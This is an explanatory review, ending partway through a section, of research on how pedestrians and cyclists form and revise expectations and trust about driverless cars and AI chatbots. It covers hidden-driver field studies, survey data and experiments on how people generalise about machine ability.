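# How people form and revise expectations about autonomous agents they encounter

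## Encounters, expectations and trust: the basic ideas

A pedestrian reaches a crossing as a car with nobody in the driver's seat comes towards her. The car is an autonomous vehicle (AV), meaning that it drives itself. Before she steps off the kerb, she has to predict whether its sensors have detected her, whether it will stop, and whether it will stay stopped until she is across. She can't look for a driver's glance or wave, so she has to rely on the car's movement, perhaps a light or message on its bodywork, and whatever she has seen or heard of such cars before.

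Psychologists, traffic researchers and specialists in human-robot interaction study how people predict what autonomous agents will do and revise those predictions when an agent does something unexpected. Most of the evidence concerns pedestrians and cyclists who met driverless cars, real or staged. A smaller body of work covers delivery robots and software agents, which are programs that do tasks for their owners, such as sending email, and so reach people who never asked to deal with them. People may walk in front of a car that does not brake if they expect too much of it, or stand at the kerb while a stopped car blocks the road if they expect too little.

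### How many people meet these machines

Encounters with AVs were rare until a few years ago but now happen daily in some cities, mostly because of robotaxis, AVs that carry paying passengers with no driver. Waymo, an American operator owned by Alphabet, had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, 2026). *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) cites an interim target of 8,000 by the end of 2026, which would mean doubling the fleet in about ten weeks. The company's driverless service reached 14 cities in September (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026).

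Chinese operators are growing at a similar pace. Pony.ai had 2,768 vehicles on 30 September 2026 and was aiming for 3,500 by the end of the year, according to *小马智行三季度Robotaxi收入占比首度逼近四成，经营杠杆效应逐步显现* on the financial news site 每经网 (2026). *小马智行*, an article that the business site 虎嗅网 (2026) republished from a WeChat account, reports that Pony.ai's rival WeRide had more than 1,800 vehicles at the end of July and that Baidu's Apollo Go service was in 30 cities by October. Even without Baidu's cars, these fleets total roughly 8,500 vehicles.

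Ride counts understate how often bystanders meet driverless cars. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, used state regulators' data to show that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, about 51,000 a day. Over the third quarter, 47.9% of the 33.3 million miles its cars drove there had no rider aboard, so a pedestrian who looks through the windscreen will often see no one in the car. Remote staff also stepped in to help a car 161,824 times that quarter, so a Waymo stopped in the road may be waiting for them rather than for a pedestrian to cross.

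The exposure is recent as well as large. Waymo's cars drove more than 271 million miles between September 2020 and June 2026, by the company's own count (Turnbull, 2026, *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta*). California mileage in the next three months alone equals about an eighth of that total.

### Bystanders and users

A robotaxi passenger is a user. She ordered the car, the operator's app told her what would happen, and she can end the ride. A pedestrian at a crossing is a bystander, someone who meets a machine without having chosen to use it. Nobody has given her instructions, and she cannot switch the car off.

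Research on robots was slow to consider people who find themselves near a robot without seeking one out. In *The Forgotten in HRI*, a call for papers for a workshop on human-robot interaction, Rosenthal-von der Pütten (2020) complained that the field had mostly run laboratory studies and urged it to include these "incidentally copresent persons". Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2024), who made video studies of delivery robots, list that term alongside "bystander" and "passer-by". The terms overlap heavily, and one person can move between the roles. For example, a robotaxi passenger becomes a bystander to the next car as soon as she gets out.

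Regular passengers have more opportunity than bystanders to learn how an autonomous car behaves. A passenger watches the same system handle hundreds of junctions, and the company can explain a hard stop to her afterwards. A bystander sees a few seconds of one car's behaviour and usually never finds out why it did or didn't brake.

### Expectation, trust and reliance

An expectation is a person's prediction of what the machine will do next. She may state it when asked or show it by stepping into the road. Trust is her willingness to rely on the machine when being wrong could cause harm, and reliance is actually doing so.

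Everyday speech often blurs the differences between trust, expectations, intentions and behaviour, and so did much of the early research. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, which later studies of autonomous vehicles rely on heavily, found that some researchers defined trust as an expectation, others as an intention and others as a behaviour. Lee and See related these concepts using a scheme from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. They classed trust as an attitude, a person's sense that an agent will help her reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she is vulnerable.

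Suppose a pedestrian at a crossing believes that driverless cars brake for people. Her willingness to depend on that belief is trust. She then decides to cross, and the act of crossing is reliance. Other factors can affect each step. She may trust the car but wait because she has a small child with her, or distrust it but cross because her bus is about to leave. The number of people who cross in front of a driverless car is therefore only indirect evidence of trust, and a high score on a trust questionnaire does not guarantee that the person would cross.

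Lee and See were writing about operators such as pilots, ships' crews and paper-mill workers, and their definition has the machine acting on the person's behalf. An AV acts on behalf of its passenger. The pedestrian depends on it for one thing, that it not hit her. That is enough for the idea of trust to apply, since Lee and See exclude only cases where a person does not depend on the agent for anything she wants. But she has much less to base her trust on. They name three kinds of information that support it:

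- Performance is what the machine does and has done, including how reliably it does it. The pedestrian can see this, for one car and a few seconds at a time.
- Process is how the machine works. She may know that the car has cameras and laser sensors, but hardly anyone on the pavement knows how its software turns their readings into a decision to brake.
- Purpose is why its designers built it. A passenger can assume that they meant the car to carry her safely, while the pedestrian has to guess how much thought they gave to people outside it.

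Lee and See argue that trust can be robust when it rests on several of these supports but tends to be volatile when it rests on only one. If they are right, a surprise should change a bystander's trust more than a regular passenger's, because the bystander's trust rests mostly on a few observed performances.

Hoff and Bashir's later review, *Trust in automation* (2015), sorts the sources of variation in trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to rely on machines. Situational trust depends on the circumstances, such as heavy rain, a wide road or a pedestrian in a hurry. Learned trust comes from experience of the system. Someone meeting her first driverless car has almost no learned trust, so her trust depends mostly on her disposition, the situation and hearsay. Lee and See reached a similar view from studies of trust between people, where predisposition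 matters most while a situation is ambiguous and matters less as the parties get to know each other.

The evidence Lee and See collected suggests, if anything, that trusting people are less at risk than others. In a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, compared with 18.7% for people who scored low. High-trust people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine, though Lee and See offer this only as a possibility for further study.

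Both frameworks are based on people who were using a machine. Hoff and Bashir drew on 127 experiments from 2002 to 2013, all of which had people working with an automated system to achieve a goal. Applying their layers to bystanders is reasonable but goes beyond the evidence they reviewed. Lee and See also warn that cultural differences may keep findings on trust from carrying over from one country to another, which matters because the largest fleets are in the United States and China.

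### Calibration, overtrust and undertrust

Calibration is the match between people's trust in a machine and how well it performs. Overtrust means trusting the machine more than its performance warrants, and undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, means trusting it less than that.

Operators have a long history of both overtrusting and undertrusting automation. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit. The two errors differ more in severity for bystanders. A pedestrian who overtrusts an AV can be hit by it, while one who undertrusts it loses a few seconds at the kerb, so trusting AVs slightly less than their record warrants is not obviously a mistake. But the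 delays add up in a city with thousands of AVs, and a car that waits for people who will not cross also holds up the traffic behind it.

*Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles* (Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz, 2019) describes two refinements of the concept of overtrust from earlier work. Wagner and colleagues divide overtrust into underestimating how likely a machine is to fail and underestimating how bad the failure would be. A pedestrian can correctly judge how likely a car is to fail and still underestimate how badly a collision at 30 km/h would injure them. Inagaki and Itoh distinguish overtrust, a mistaken judgement of the situation, from overreliance, the poor decision to act that may follow from it.

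A person's average level of trust can be right while her trust in a particular moment is badly wrong. Lee and See therefore add two further measures of fit, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability, so a pedestrian who trusts an excellent system and a mediocre one about equally has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. Turnbull, writing in Atlanta, mentions reports of Waymo cars driving past stopped school buses and into active crime scenes, alongside company figures showing far fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers have. No single level of trust fits such a car, so a well-calibrated resident would trust it at an ordinary crossing and be wary of it near a school bus.

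### Implicit and explicit cues

An implicit cue is information carried by the vehicle's movement, such as its speed, its distance and the way it brakes. An explicit cue is a deliberate message, such as a gesture, a light or a line of text. When a car has no driver to wave or nod, designers can put the message on an external display, which shows lights, symbols or text to people nearby.

The boundary is less tidy than these definitions suggest. Markkula, Madigan and colleagues (2020), in *Defining interactions*, found that researchers had drawn it in varying places, and proposed sorting road users' behaviour by its effect. A road user has to move and has to perceive. A behaviour can accomplish either task, signal something about it to others, or ask others to do it. They add a seventh category for showing thanks or annoyance. Applied to vehicles, the scheme looks like this:

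| | Accomplishes it | Signals it | Requests it from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Movement** | The car slows down | The car slows early and visibly, or a display shows that it will yield | A display shows pedestrians a "walk" symbol |
| **Perception** | The car edges forward for a better view of a junction | A display shows that the car has detected a pedestrian | An emergency vehicle sounds its siren |

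Braking belongs in two cells because it changes where the car will be and also signals that change to the pedestrian, whether or not an engineer meant it to. The scheme also shows that the hardest of her three questions is whether the car will stay stopped. She can learn from a display whether the car has detected her, and from its slowing whether it will stop. Once it is stationary, she has no change of speed to read, and movement alone gives her very little evidence.

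Markkula and colleagues reserve the word "interaction" for cases where both parties adapt to each other. If a pedestrian waits while a car drives past exactly as it would have on an empty road, only the pedestrian has adapted, so this does not count as an interaction. She often cannot tell whether the car failed to detect her or detected her and kept going because it had priority, although she should expect different things from the next car in each case.

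### Four ways of studying encounters

In a hidden-driver study, researchers disguise a driver as a car seat so that an ordinary car looks driverless, and record how people on a real street respond. The method shows how unprepared people behave in traffic, but researchers cannot ethically stage a dangerous failure, and they can learn what passers-by were thinking only by stopping them to ask.

In a virtual-reality experiment, participants wearing headsets decide whether to cross in front of a simulated car whose approach the experimenter controls exactly. The experimenter can safely make the car signal one thing and do another, but because participants are in no physical danger from the car, they may take different risks than they would on a real road.

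In observational studies of deployed vehicles, researchers film or log the people around them, including people who have met the vehicles many times. This is arguably the most realistic method, but researchers cannot control what the vehicles do and have to infer people's expectations from how they move.

Researchers use surveys to ask large numbers of people what they expect of autonomous machines and how much they trust them, and to compare answers across countries, age groups and years. Surveys record what people say, and respondents who have never encountered a driverless car are describing one they have imagined.

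Studies of these encounters trade realism against control. Holländer and colleagues put 18 people through 12 virtual crossings each. In every trial the car appeared 39 metres away at 30 km/h, less than five seconds from the pedestrian if it did not slow, and for half the participants the display was wrong on the ninth trial. This produced 216 comparable decisions in a space about three metres square. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025) instead placed a covertly operated robot on city streets, where it appeared to need help. Over 15.5 hours, 29 passers-by helped. The reported foot traffic implies that some 13,000 people went by, so about one in 450 helped. Observation has since become easier because robots now work in places where people go anyway, and *Walking with Robots* (2026) analyses video of people meeting them in transit spaces.

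The date of a study matters as much as its method. In April 2019, Holländer and colleagues knew of no published experiment on pedestrians' overtrust in AVs. Most participants in experiments from those years had never met a driverless car, so their behaviour is evidence about first encounters, whereas a commuter in San Francisco or Guangzhou in 2026 may have had hundreds of encounters.

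## Noticing that nobody is driving

Even a bystander with definite expectations about AVs won't apply them if she mistakes an AV for an ordinary car. If it stops smoothly and she never looks at the driver's seat, she learns nothing about AVs. Conversely, if glare on a windscreen hides a human driver, she may think the seat is empty and attribute that person's bad driving to a machine. How often people notice a missing driver therefore limits what they can learn about AVs from encounters. Most of the measurements come from hidden-driver studies done between 2015 and 2022.

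### Staging a car with no driver

Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues developed the method for *Ghost Driver* (2016) at Stanford University in the winter of 2015. California law then required a human in the driver's seat of any self-driving car on a public street, so they could not use an empty car. They took the idea of disguising the driver from a YouTube prank.

They shaped the outline of a car seat in wire mesh, stiffened it with papier-mâché and pulled an ordinary seat cover over it. They covered the mesh around the driver's head with only thin black fabric so that he could see out to the sides. He wore black clothes and gloves and steered with his hands at the bottom of the wheel, out of sight of people outside. The team then dressed up the car, an electric Volkswagen Golf, with a laser sensor and cameras on the roof, radars on the front, and stickers on the bonnet and doors that read "Stanford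 Autonomous Car".

The driver first practised the course without the costume, then tried the costume on in a quiet waiting area, and finally drove the course in costume with no pedestrians around. There was no standard for how an AV should drive, and the team wanted people to notice the car, so they trained him to accelerate safely but conspicuously.

The car had to reach the crossing just as a pedestrian did, which proved difficult. A coordinator watched people approach and radioed the driver with their direction, rough speed and distance, and whether they were alone or in a group. The team suggest a simpler method for later studies, in which the car sets off when a pedestrian passes a mark on the pavement. The mark would be placed so that the walk to the crossing takes as long as the drive.

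Cameras in the car, on its roof and across the street recorded what happened. Afterwards, an interviewer stopped the pedestrian, explained the study, asked for consent and then asked nine questions, starting with an open request to describe the encounter and becoming more specific. The fifth was whether she had thought the car was moving on its own, and the sixth was whether she could tell that there was no driver. The sixth question revealed that the seat was empty, which may have tempted some people to say they had noticed.

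Studies most often hide the driver with a seat costume, but *Understanding cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews* (Berge, de Winter and colleagues, 2024) lists others that used tinted windscreens, mirror film, a dummy steering wheel, or controls on the passenger's side.

In August 2017 Ford and the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute took the costume from campus to the streets of Arlington, Virginia. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute (2017) described several months of earlier trials, first in controlled areas, then in quiet ones and finally in a city. Ford (2017) reported driving a Transit Connect van about 1,800 miles over more than 150 hours. A light bar on the windscreen signalled when the van was driving itself, yielding or setting off, and the researchers activated it more than 1,650 times.

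Andy Schaudt, who directed the project at Virginia Tech and was one of the drivers, described the suit to Vice. Magnets held it together, so he could lean forward and shed it if he needed to act quickly. There were separate headpieces for day and night, and nobody drove for more than three hours at a stretch. People who came right up to the window could see the driver's arms and legs, and a television reporter who did so exposed the study. It seemed to Schaudt that most passers-by carried on, while those who became convinced that the seat was empty stopped to look or took out their phones.

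Axios' *Undercover 'driverless' car tests light signals for pedestrians* (2017) reported that results would follow that autumn. Ford later said, in a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive, that the signals "did not encourage any unsafe behavior by other road users". None of these accounts gives the share of people who noticed the empty seat. That figure would have been useful because Arlington's commuters were much more typical of the public than the students in most of the other studies.

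### How people at Stanford reacted

Rothenbücher and colleagues filmed 67 people over three days, 49 where a car park exit crossed a pavement and 18 at a campus roundabout busy with cyclists, whom they could not safely stop for questions. They interviewed 30 people.

Of those 30, 24 had noticed there was no driver, four were unsure and two had not noticed. Twenty-six thought the car was driving itself, two did not know how it was moving, and two thought someone might be controlling it remotely. So at least two people believed the car was driving itself without being sure the seat was empty, perhaps because they had read the stickers.

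Almost everyone crossed as if the car were ordinary. The driver was cautious on the first day. On the second, he approached faster, braked later and, after a full stop, let the car start forward again just as the pedestrian was about to cross. The team meant this to imitate an AV that detects pedestrians unreliably. Only two of the 67 people clearly avoided walking in front of the car, both on the second day. They went around it and looked for a driver who could explain what it was doing. Others hesitated, including one who waited, began to cross and stopped again when the car started forward.

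Rothenbücher and colleagues concluded that people keep to their usual habits around a driverless car until it does something odd. They suggested that pedestrians are used to crossing without seeing a driver, for example at night. That is plausible, but they had no comparison group who met the same car with its driver in view, so they could only judge by eye whether people's paths were normal. Pedestrians also had priority at the car-park exit, so crossing there took less trust than stepping out in front of moving traffic would have.

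The interviewers also asked whether the car had done what people expected. Of the 22 who answered, 19 said yes, two had expected nothing in particular, and one said no and compared the car to an insecure driver. The 19 yes answers are hard to interpret. The interviewer had already told people that the car was autonomous, so some may have decided only afterwards what they had expected. People who liked the car may also have been more willing to stop and talk. And someone who thinks of AVs as unfinished machines may have said yes even if the car lurched.

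The comments suggest that some people did think of them that way. One person was upset when the car crept forward, but less so than with a human driver, saying "if it were a person I'd have a really negative reaction". Rothenbücher and colleagues saw this tolerance in nearly everyone, as though people were making allowances for a car that was still learning. Yet some of the same pedestrians hoped for more from the car than from a person, because a machine does not make human mistakes. One who had just crossed in front of it felt that, with nobody at the wheel, the risk had been higher than it seemed, but added that "there are no human errors, there are just car sensors".

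Rothenbücher and colleagues suggest that the two attitudes are based on different information. Seeing the empty seat makes a pedestrian uneasy, while her general idea of how AVs work reassures her. If so, noticing the missing driver can raise or lower her trust, depending on what she already believes about AVs.

Li, Currano and colleagues (2020), in *On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors*, used the hidden-driver method in the Netherlands with 130 pedestrians. People there, too, changed their behaviour around the car. Groups looked at it for longer than lone pedestrians did, but looked at a normal car for less time. Perhaps people in groups point the odd car out to one another, which would make noticing it partly social.

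Li and colleagues then showed videos of hidden-driver cars to 101 people online. Fewer of them believed that the car drove itself than people in the field had. Among the factors examined, which included the car's characteristics and the viewers' feelings, only noticing that no driver was visible significantly predicted belief. This supports hiding the driver instead of relying on fake sensors alone. But the finding is a correlation among people watching videos, and belief could also lead to noticing, since a viewer who already suspects that a car is autonomous has a reason to check the driver's seat.

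### Two ways to be wrong

The Stanford figure of 24 out of 30 comes only from people who encountered a car with a hidden driver, so it does not show how many people would have said the same about an ordinary car whose driver they did not see.

In *Effects of a light-based communication approach as an external HMI* (human-machine interface), Hensch, Neumann and colleagues (2019) drove a van around a university car park in Chemnitz, Germany, for three days in June 2018, with the driver either hidden in a seat suit or in plain view. They put a similar suit over the passenger seat so that the two seats would look alike. Interviewers questioned 173 people just after the van came into view.

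When the driver wore the suit, 79% of interviewees said they had not seen a driver, which resembles the Stanford result. But only 52% said they had seen him when he sat in plain view, probably because of glare on the windscreen, so up to 48% would have said there was no driver even without the suit.

A miss is a failure to notice that the driver's seat is empty, and a false alarm is a report of no driver when someone is driving. By these definitions, the Chemnitz interviews found up to 21% misses and up to 48% false alarms. The false alarms are explained by the question, which was whether people had seen any driver in the vehicle. People could honestly answer "no" whether they had seen an empty seat, seen only reflections or never looked. Berge and colleagues also distinguish failing to see a driver from seeing that there is none.

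Suppose 100 people pass the van with its driver hidden and another 100 pass it with him in view. Going by the Chemnitz figures, 79 of the first group and 48 of the second would report no driver. Of those 127 reports, 62% would be right, compared with 50% if people answered by tossing a coin.

The share of people who notice that nobody is driving also depends on how researchers count those who are unsure. Hensch and colleagues report no "unsure" category, so their 79% may or may not include people who could not make out the seat. Rothenbücher and colleagues did count unsure people separately. They had only 30 interviewees, so the share who noticed rises from the reported 80% to 92% if the four unsure people are left out, or 93% if they are counted as noticing. Inside Autonomous Vehicles reported that more than 80% of the 64 people surveyed for *On face value* (2025), a Nottingham study by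 Large, Harvey and colleagues, believed that the car drove itself. A share like that can also shift with the way researchers count unsure answers.

In Chemnitz, 59% of people who met the van with its driver hidden thought it drove itself. When the driver was visible, 69% did not think so, leaving up to 31% who did or were undecided. Hiding the driver in a costume may therefore have raised the share who believed the van drove itself by as little as 28 percentage points.

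People in Chemnitz felt somewhat safer when the van's driver was in view. The effect was small and only just statistically significant, and in follow-up tests it appeared only when a flashing light on the roof signalled that the van was approaching. About half of the people in the plain-view group had not noticed the driver, so the comparison probably understates how much seeing a driver reassures people. Pedestrians turned their heads towards the van for about as long whether or not the driver was in view.

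Berge and colleagues distinguished between noticing that nobody is driving and being able to notice it. On weekends in November and December 2022, they had 37 cyclists ride a 530-metre route on a closed part of the Delft University of Technology campus. A grey Toyota Yaris approached at about 10 km/h and stopped about 1.5 metres from the cycle path. Each cyclist passed it eight times. In four of those passes, the driver wore a car-seat costume, and in the other four, the driver held the top of the wheel and looked straight at the cyclist.

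The experimenters did not mention driverless cars before the first four passes. They then asked the cyclists what they had looked at and whether anything had stood out. Eleven of the 37 (30%) said the driver was missing, 19 mentioned a driver without saying one was absent, and seven did not mention a driver. One cyclist noticed only while passing and turned round to look, out of curiosity.

For the next four passes, the experimenters explained that the car sometimes drove itself and asked the cyclists to call out "Yes, driver" or "No driver" as early as they could. The cyclists also had to read two letters from a sign on the way, which kept them from staring at the car the whole time. Of the 136 judgements recorded from 34 cyclists, 127 (93%) were right, and six cyclists made all nine mistakes. They called out "Yes, driver" on four of the 68 passes where the seat looked empty, and "No driver"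 on five of the 68 where someone was plainly there.

| | Who | Reported no driver when the driver was hidden | Reported no driver when the driver was in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rothenbücher and colleagues, 2015 | 30 pedestrians | 80%, with 13% unsure | Not tested |
| Hensch and colleagues, 2018 | 173 pedestrians, split between conditions | 79% did not see a driver | Up to 48% did not see the driver |
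| Berge and colleagues, 2022, before instruction | 37 cyclists | 30% mentioned it unprompted | Not tested |
| Berge and colleagues, 2022, told to look | 34 cyclists | 94% of judgements | 7% of judgements |

The Delft cyclists could see the driver's seat well enough, so it was mostly their attention that changed between the two sessions. In the ten seconds before they passed the car, they looked at it 27% of the time in the first session and 45% in the second. When they were five to ten metres away, they looked at it 26% of the time in the first session and 65% in the second, when they looked mostly around the driver's position. They also slowed down slightly more in the second session, perhaps to give themselves time.

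The 30% probably understates how many cyclists noticed the empty seat, because some may have seen it and not thought it worth mentioning. The 93% is probably too high for a real street, because the car was slow, the path was closed to other traffic, and the cyclists knew that an empty seat was likely. A bystander outside an experiment who has no reason to wonder who is driving is more like the cyclists in their first session, so many people may pass an unmarked AV without realising what it is.

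### Props, campuses and robotaxis

The stickers and sensors on the Stanford car drew attention to it and marked it as autonomous. Rothenbücher and colleagues credit these props with getting most people to notice the car eventually and then look for the driver. Moore, Currano and colleagues (2019) also used props on their car, and in *The Case for Implicit External Human-Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles* they thought it likely that few pedestrians would have noticed the missing driver without the props. The Stanford rates therefore show how often people spot a car that is visibly marked as autonomous.

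People can notice a light on a vehicle without realizing that it marks the vehicle as driverless. In Chemnitz, 89% of interviewees noticed the light bar on the van's roof, but of the 137 who were asked what it meant, 52 had no idea, 22 thought of the police, and only 10 connected it with an automated or driverless vehicle. The van in Arlington also had lights, but no sensors on the roof. Schaudt thought the lack of sensors might explain why nobody jumped out in front of the van to test it, as people had reportedly done with AVs on the West Coast.

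A study's location also affects its result. Hensch and colleagues suggest that their passers-by were less convinced than Stanford's because people expect AVs in Silicon Valley more than they do in Chemnitz. Most of the evidence on detection comes from students and staff at technical universities. In Delft, 36 of the 37 cyclists had a bachelor's or master's degree. Such participants may know more about AVs than the general public and be more likely to conclude that a car with an empty driver's seat is driving itself.

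Berge and colleagues list earlier studies in which the share of participants who believed the staged automation was real ranges from 40% to 100%. They attribute the differences to circumstances such as how modern the car looks. Few of the 2010s figures can therefore be generalized to the public, and a difference between two cities may come from the cars used.

Robotaxis have since changed the task. A bystander who knows the operator's name and the shape of its roof sensors can identify the car from a distance, from the side or through glare, without finding the driver's seat. None of the studies above used a real robotaxi, so we can only infer how much easier this makes recognition, but the arithmetic of rare events suggests that it helps a great deal.

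Suppose one car in fifty on a street is driverless and unmarked, and a bystander judges every car as accurately as the Delft cyclists did when told to look. Out of 1,000 cars, she would correctly identify about 19 of the 20 driverless ones, but she would also mistake about 72 of the other 980 for driverless. Roughly four in five of the cars she took for driverless would therefore have a driver. Real bystanders would raise fewer false alarms, since most people assume that a driver they cannot see is there, but they would miss more of the driverless cars. Branding reduces both errors, because ordinary cars do not carry a robotaxi's name.

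A car with a company's logo may still have an employee driving it, however, and a bystander who relies on the logo would then attribute that person's decisions to the software. She may also form expectations about one company's cars rather than about AVs in general. If companies' systems differ in ability, this could help her match her trust more closely to what each system can do.

An empty driver's seat is an even less reliable sign when cars drive themselves with their owners aboard. Rothenbücher and colleagues proposed a study in which the apparent driver eats, reads or puts on make-up, because a pedestrian might think such a person was in control. A cyclist in Delft wanted automated cars to be marked so as not to be shocked by distracted people inside. Most of the other cyclists also wanted to tell AVs from ordinary cars, although a minority did not mind as long as the AVs were reliable.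 Schaudt expected sensors to shrink until an AV looked like any other vehicle, and he described his unadorned van as a simulation of that future. With a person in the front seat of an unmarked AV, a bystander could recognise it almost only by the way it moved.

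## What people expect before they meet a driverless car

A bystander who sees a car with an empty driver's seat for the first time still has some expectation of how it will behave. Most people are in roughly this position. Batur and Pendyala, in *America meets the self-driving car*, surveyed 8,567 American adults in February and March 2026 and found that 81% knew that companies offered rides in AVs, while about 7% had taken one. People who haven't ridden in one have to base their expectations on what they know about human drivers, machines and similar vehicles, and on news of other people's encounters.

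### Projection from human ability

People routinely judge ability from a few examples. A driver who can reverse a lorry into a narrow yard can presumably turn left at a junction, because people find broadly the same things hard. Two studies, which tested chatbots rather than cars, show that people reason about AI in much the same way, with worse results.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 judgements about large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 sets of test problems, in subjects from law to logic. Most randomly drawn pairs of questions produced no change, because people usually saw the two questions as unrelated,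 such as one about a television comedy and one about arithmetic. The team therefore trained a statistical model on the early responses and used it to find pairs that were more likely to change people's estimates.

The statistical model estimated that people had, on average, a 46% chance of revising their expectations after a wrong answer from the AI and a 32% chance after a right one. The difficulty of the question also seemed to matter. Someone who saw the AI answer a simple question about colours correctly would probably not change her view of its ability in chemistry, but she might well do so if it got the question wrong.

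Vafa and colleagues then compared these expectations with what eight language models got right. GPT-4, the most capable, matched expectations best for people willing to use an AI they thought was more likely to be right than wrong. For people who wanted to be 99% sure, it came last, because its successes had made them too confident about other questions. The models' scores for this 99% group ran only from 0.379 to 0.392, so the ranking is fragile. All eight models are now long out of date, but the evidence on how people generalise is less dated.

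Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people assume that what is hard for humans is hard for AI. They took 414 problems from an international school mathematics test and measured the difficulty of each by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of the problems and people solved 67%, but ChatGPT's success on a problem was almost unrelated to how hard people found it.

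Participants then predicted whether an agent would solve a given problem, and earned more if they were right. The agent was a randomly chosen person for 222 of them and ChatGPT for 911. For each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of people who had failed a problem, participants lowered their estimate of the chance of success by about 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT, though the right adjustment for ChatGPT was close to zero. They also lost more confidence in the AI when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one, and gained more when it solved a hard problem than an easy one.

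It makes sense to judge a driverless car more harshly for failing in an easy situation than in a hard one, as long as what is easy for people is also easy for the car. Suppose a pedestrian thinks there is an 80% chance that a company's cars are competent. She believes competent cars fail in 1% of easy situations and 30% of hard ones, and incompetent cars in 10% and 50%. By Bayes' rule, one failure should lower her 80% to 71% if the situation was hard and to 29% if it was easy. But if the situation is easy only for people, and even excellent driverless cars often get it wrong, she has judged a good car incompetent on weak evidence.

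Dreyfuss and Raux found the same pattern outside the laboratory, with a chatbot called Dewey that answers questions on a parenting website. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, but they showed 905 parents and expectant parents real exchanges in which it had misunderstood the question. About half saw mistakes that a person might make. The others saw answers that were equally useless but much stranger, as if a question about which car seat to buy had produced advice on baby food. The strange mistakes reduced people's belief in Dewey's performance by 80% more than the understandable ones, and their trust by 75% more. Afterwards, 39% of those who had seen the strange mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others.

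AVs also have an odd mixture of strengths and weaknesses by human standards. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, summarised a CNN investigation that reported disrupted emergency responses and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists, alongside Waymo's data showing fewer serious crashes than human drivers have. A person who blocked a fire engine would look unfit to drive. If people judge AVs the same way, they will lose too much trust after such an incident and gain too much after seeing an AV turn flawlessly across a busy junction.

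People may project human preferences as well as human abilities onto machines. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user. Their average prediction was substantially closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. A pedestrian makes a similar guess if they expect an AV to hurry through a gap because an impatient driver would.

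### The belief that a machine is either perfect or broken

Some people expect driverless cars to behave more consistently than human drivers. Participants in a 2020 study by Jayaraman and colleagues expected AVs always to stop for them. Zhao and colleagues found in 2022 that people expected AVs to yield more readily than human drivers and were prepared to take more risks around them (both studies cited in Motamedi, Marcus and Pitts, 2025, *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation*). Some of Rothenbücher's interviewees at Stanford similarly reasoned that a car without a driver makes no human errors.

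It makes some sense to expect a driverless car to be more consistent than a human driver. A human driver may stop for one pedestrian and miss the next because he glanced at his phone, which software won't do. "It stops for people" can then sound like a rule that the car follows every time. But the car also has to detect the person, and whether it does can depend on the light, the angle and anything blocking the view.

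People who expect a machine to follow a rule have reason to take a single failure seriously, because it suggests a defect that will recur. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reviews experiments in which people had no preference between human and algorithmic advisers until they saw the adviser make a mistake, and then abandoned the algorithm more readily than the human. In one of the paper's own experiments, 502 people rated whether a bad decision came from causes inside or outside the decision-maker, on a seven-point scale where higher meant outside. They attributed the decision more to outside causes when the decision-maker was a person (an average of 5.10) than when it was an algorithm (4.17).

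People can also make all-or-nothing judgements about an AI without believing it is perfect. In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, participants assigned 60 mathematics problems, one at a time, to a person or an AI and saw whether their choice succeeded. People solved 78% of the problems labelled blue and 23% of those labelled green, while the AI solved 66% of both. The best policy was to give blue problems to people and green ones to the AI. Yet when the AI had a name and wrote its answers as if typing, 34% of the 59 participants ended up giving it every problem. They had apparently taken its success on the hard green problems as a sign of general ability and overlooked its mediocre record on the easy blue ones. When the researchers presented it as an anonymous "black box", 15% of 58 participants did so, and the share who found the best policy rose from 55% to 73%.

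Other evidence suggests that people can be lenient with machines. Longoni and colleagues cite studies in which people judged harm to a pedestrian more permissible when an automated vehicle caused it than when a driver did. They also cite an experiment in which people did not punish an algorithm especially hard for a mistake if it could learn. The Stanford pedestrians likewise made allowances for a car that seemed to be still learning. Three in four respondents to Batur and Pendyala's survey wanted to be able to take manual control of an AV if something went wrong, which suggests they did not expect it to be perfect. Slotkin (2026) argues in the opinion essay *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* that drivers hold AVs to an unfair standard because most of them wrongly think they drive better than average. This may explain opposition to AVs better than it explains what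 pedestrians expect at the kerb, where their own driving is irrelevant.

### Transfer from ordinary trucks and from automation

People can also carry over trust from something similar. Ye, Che and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Wait or cross?* using automated trucks travelling in a platoon, a convoy in which computers keep the gaps short. Very few pedestrians have met one, so their views must come from somewhere else.

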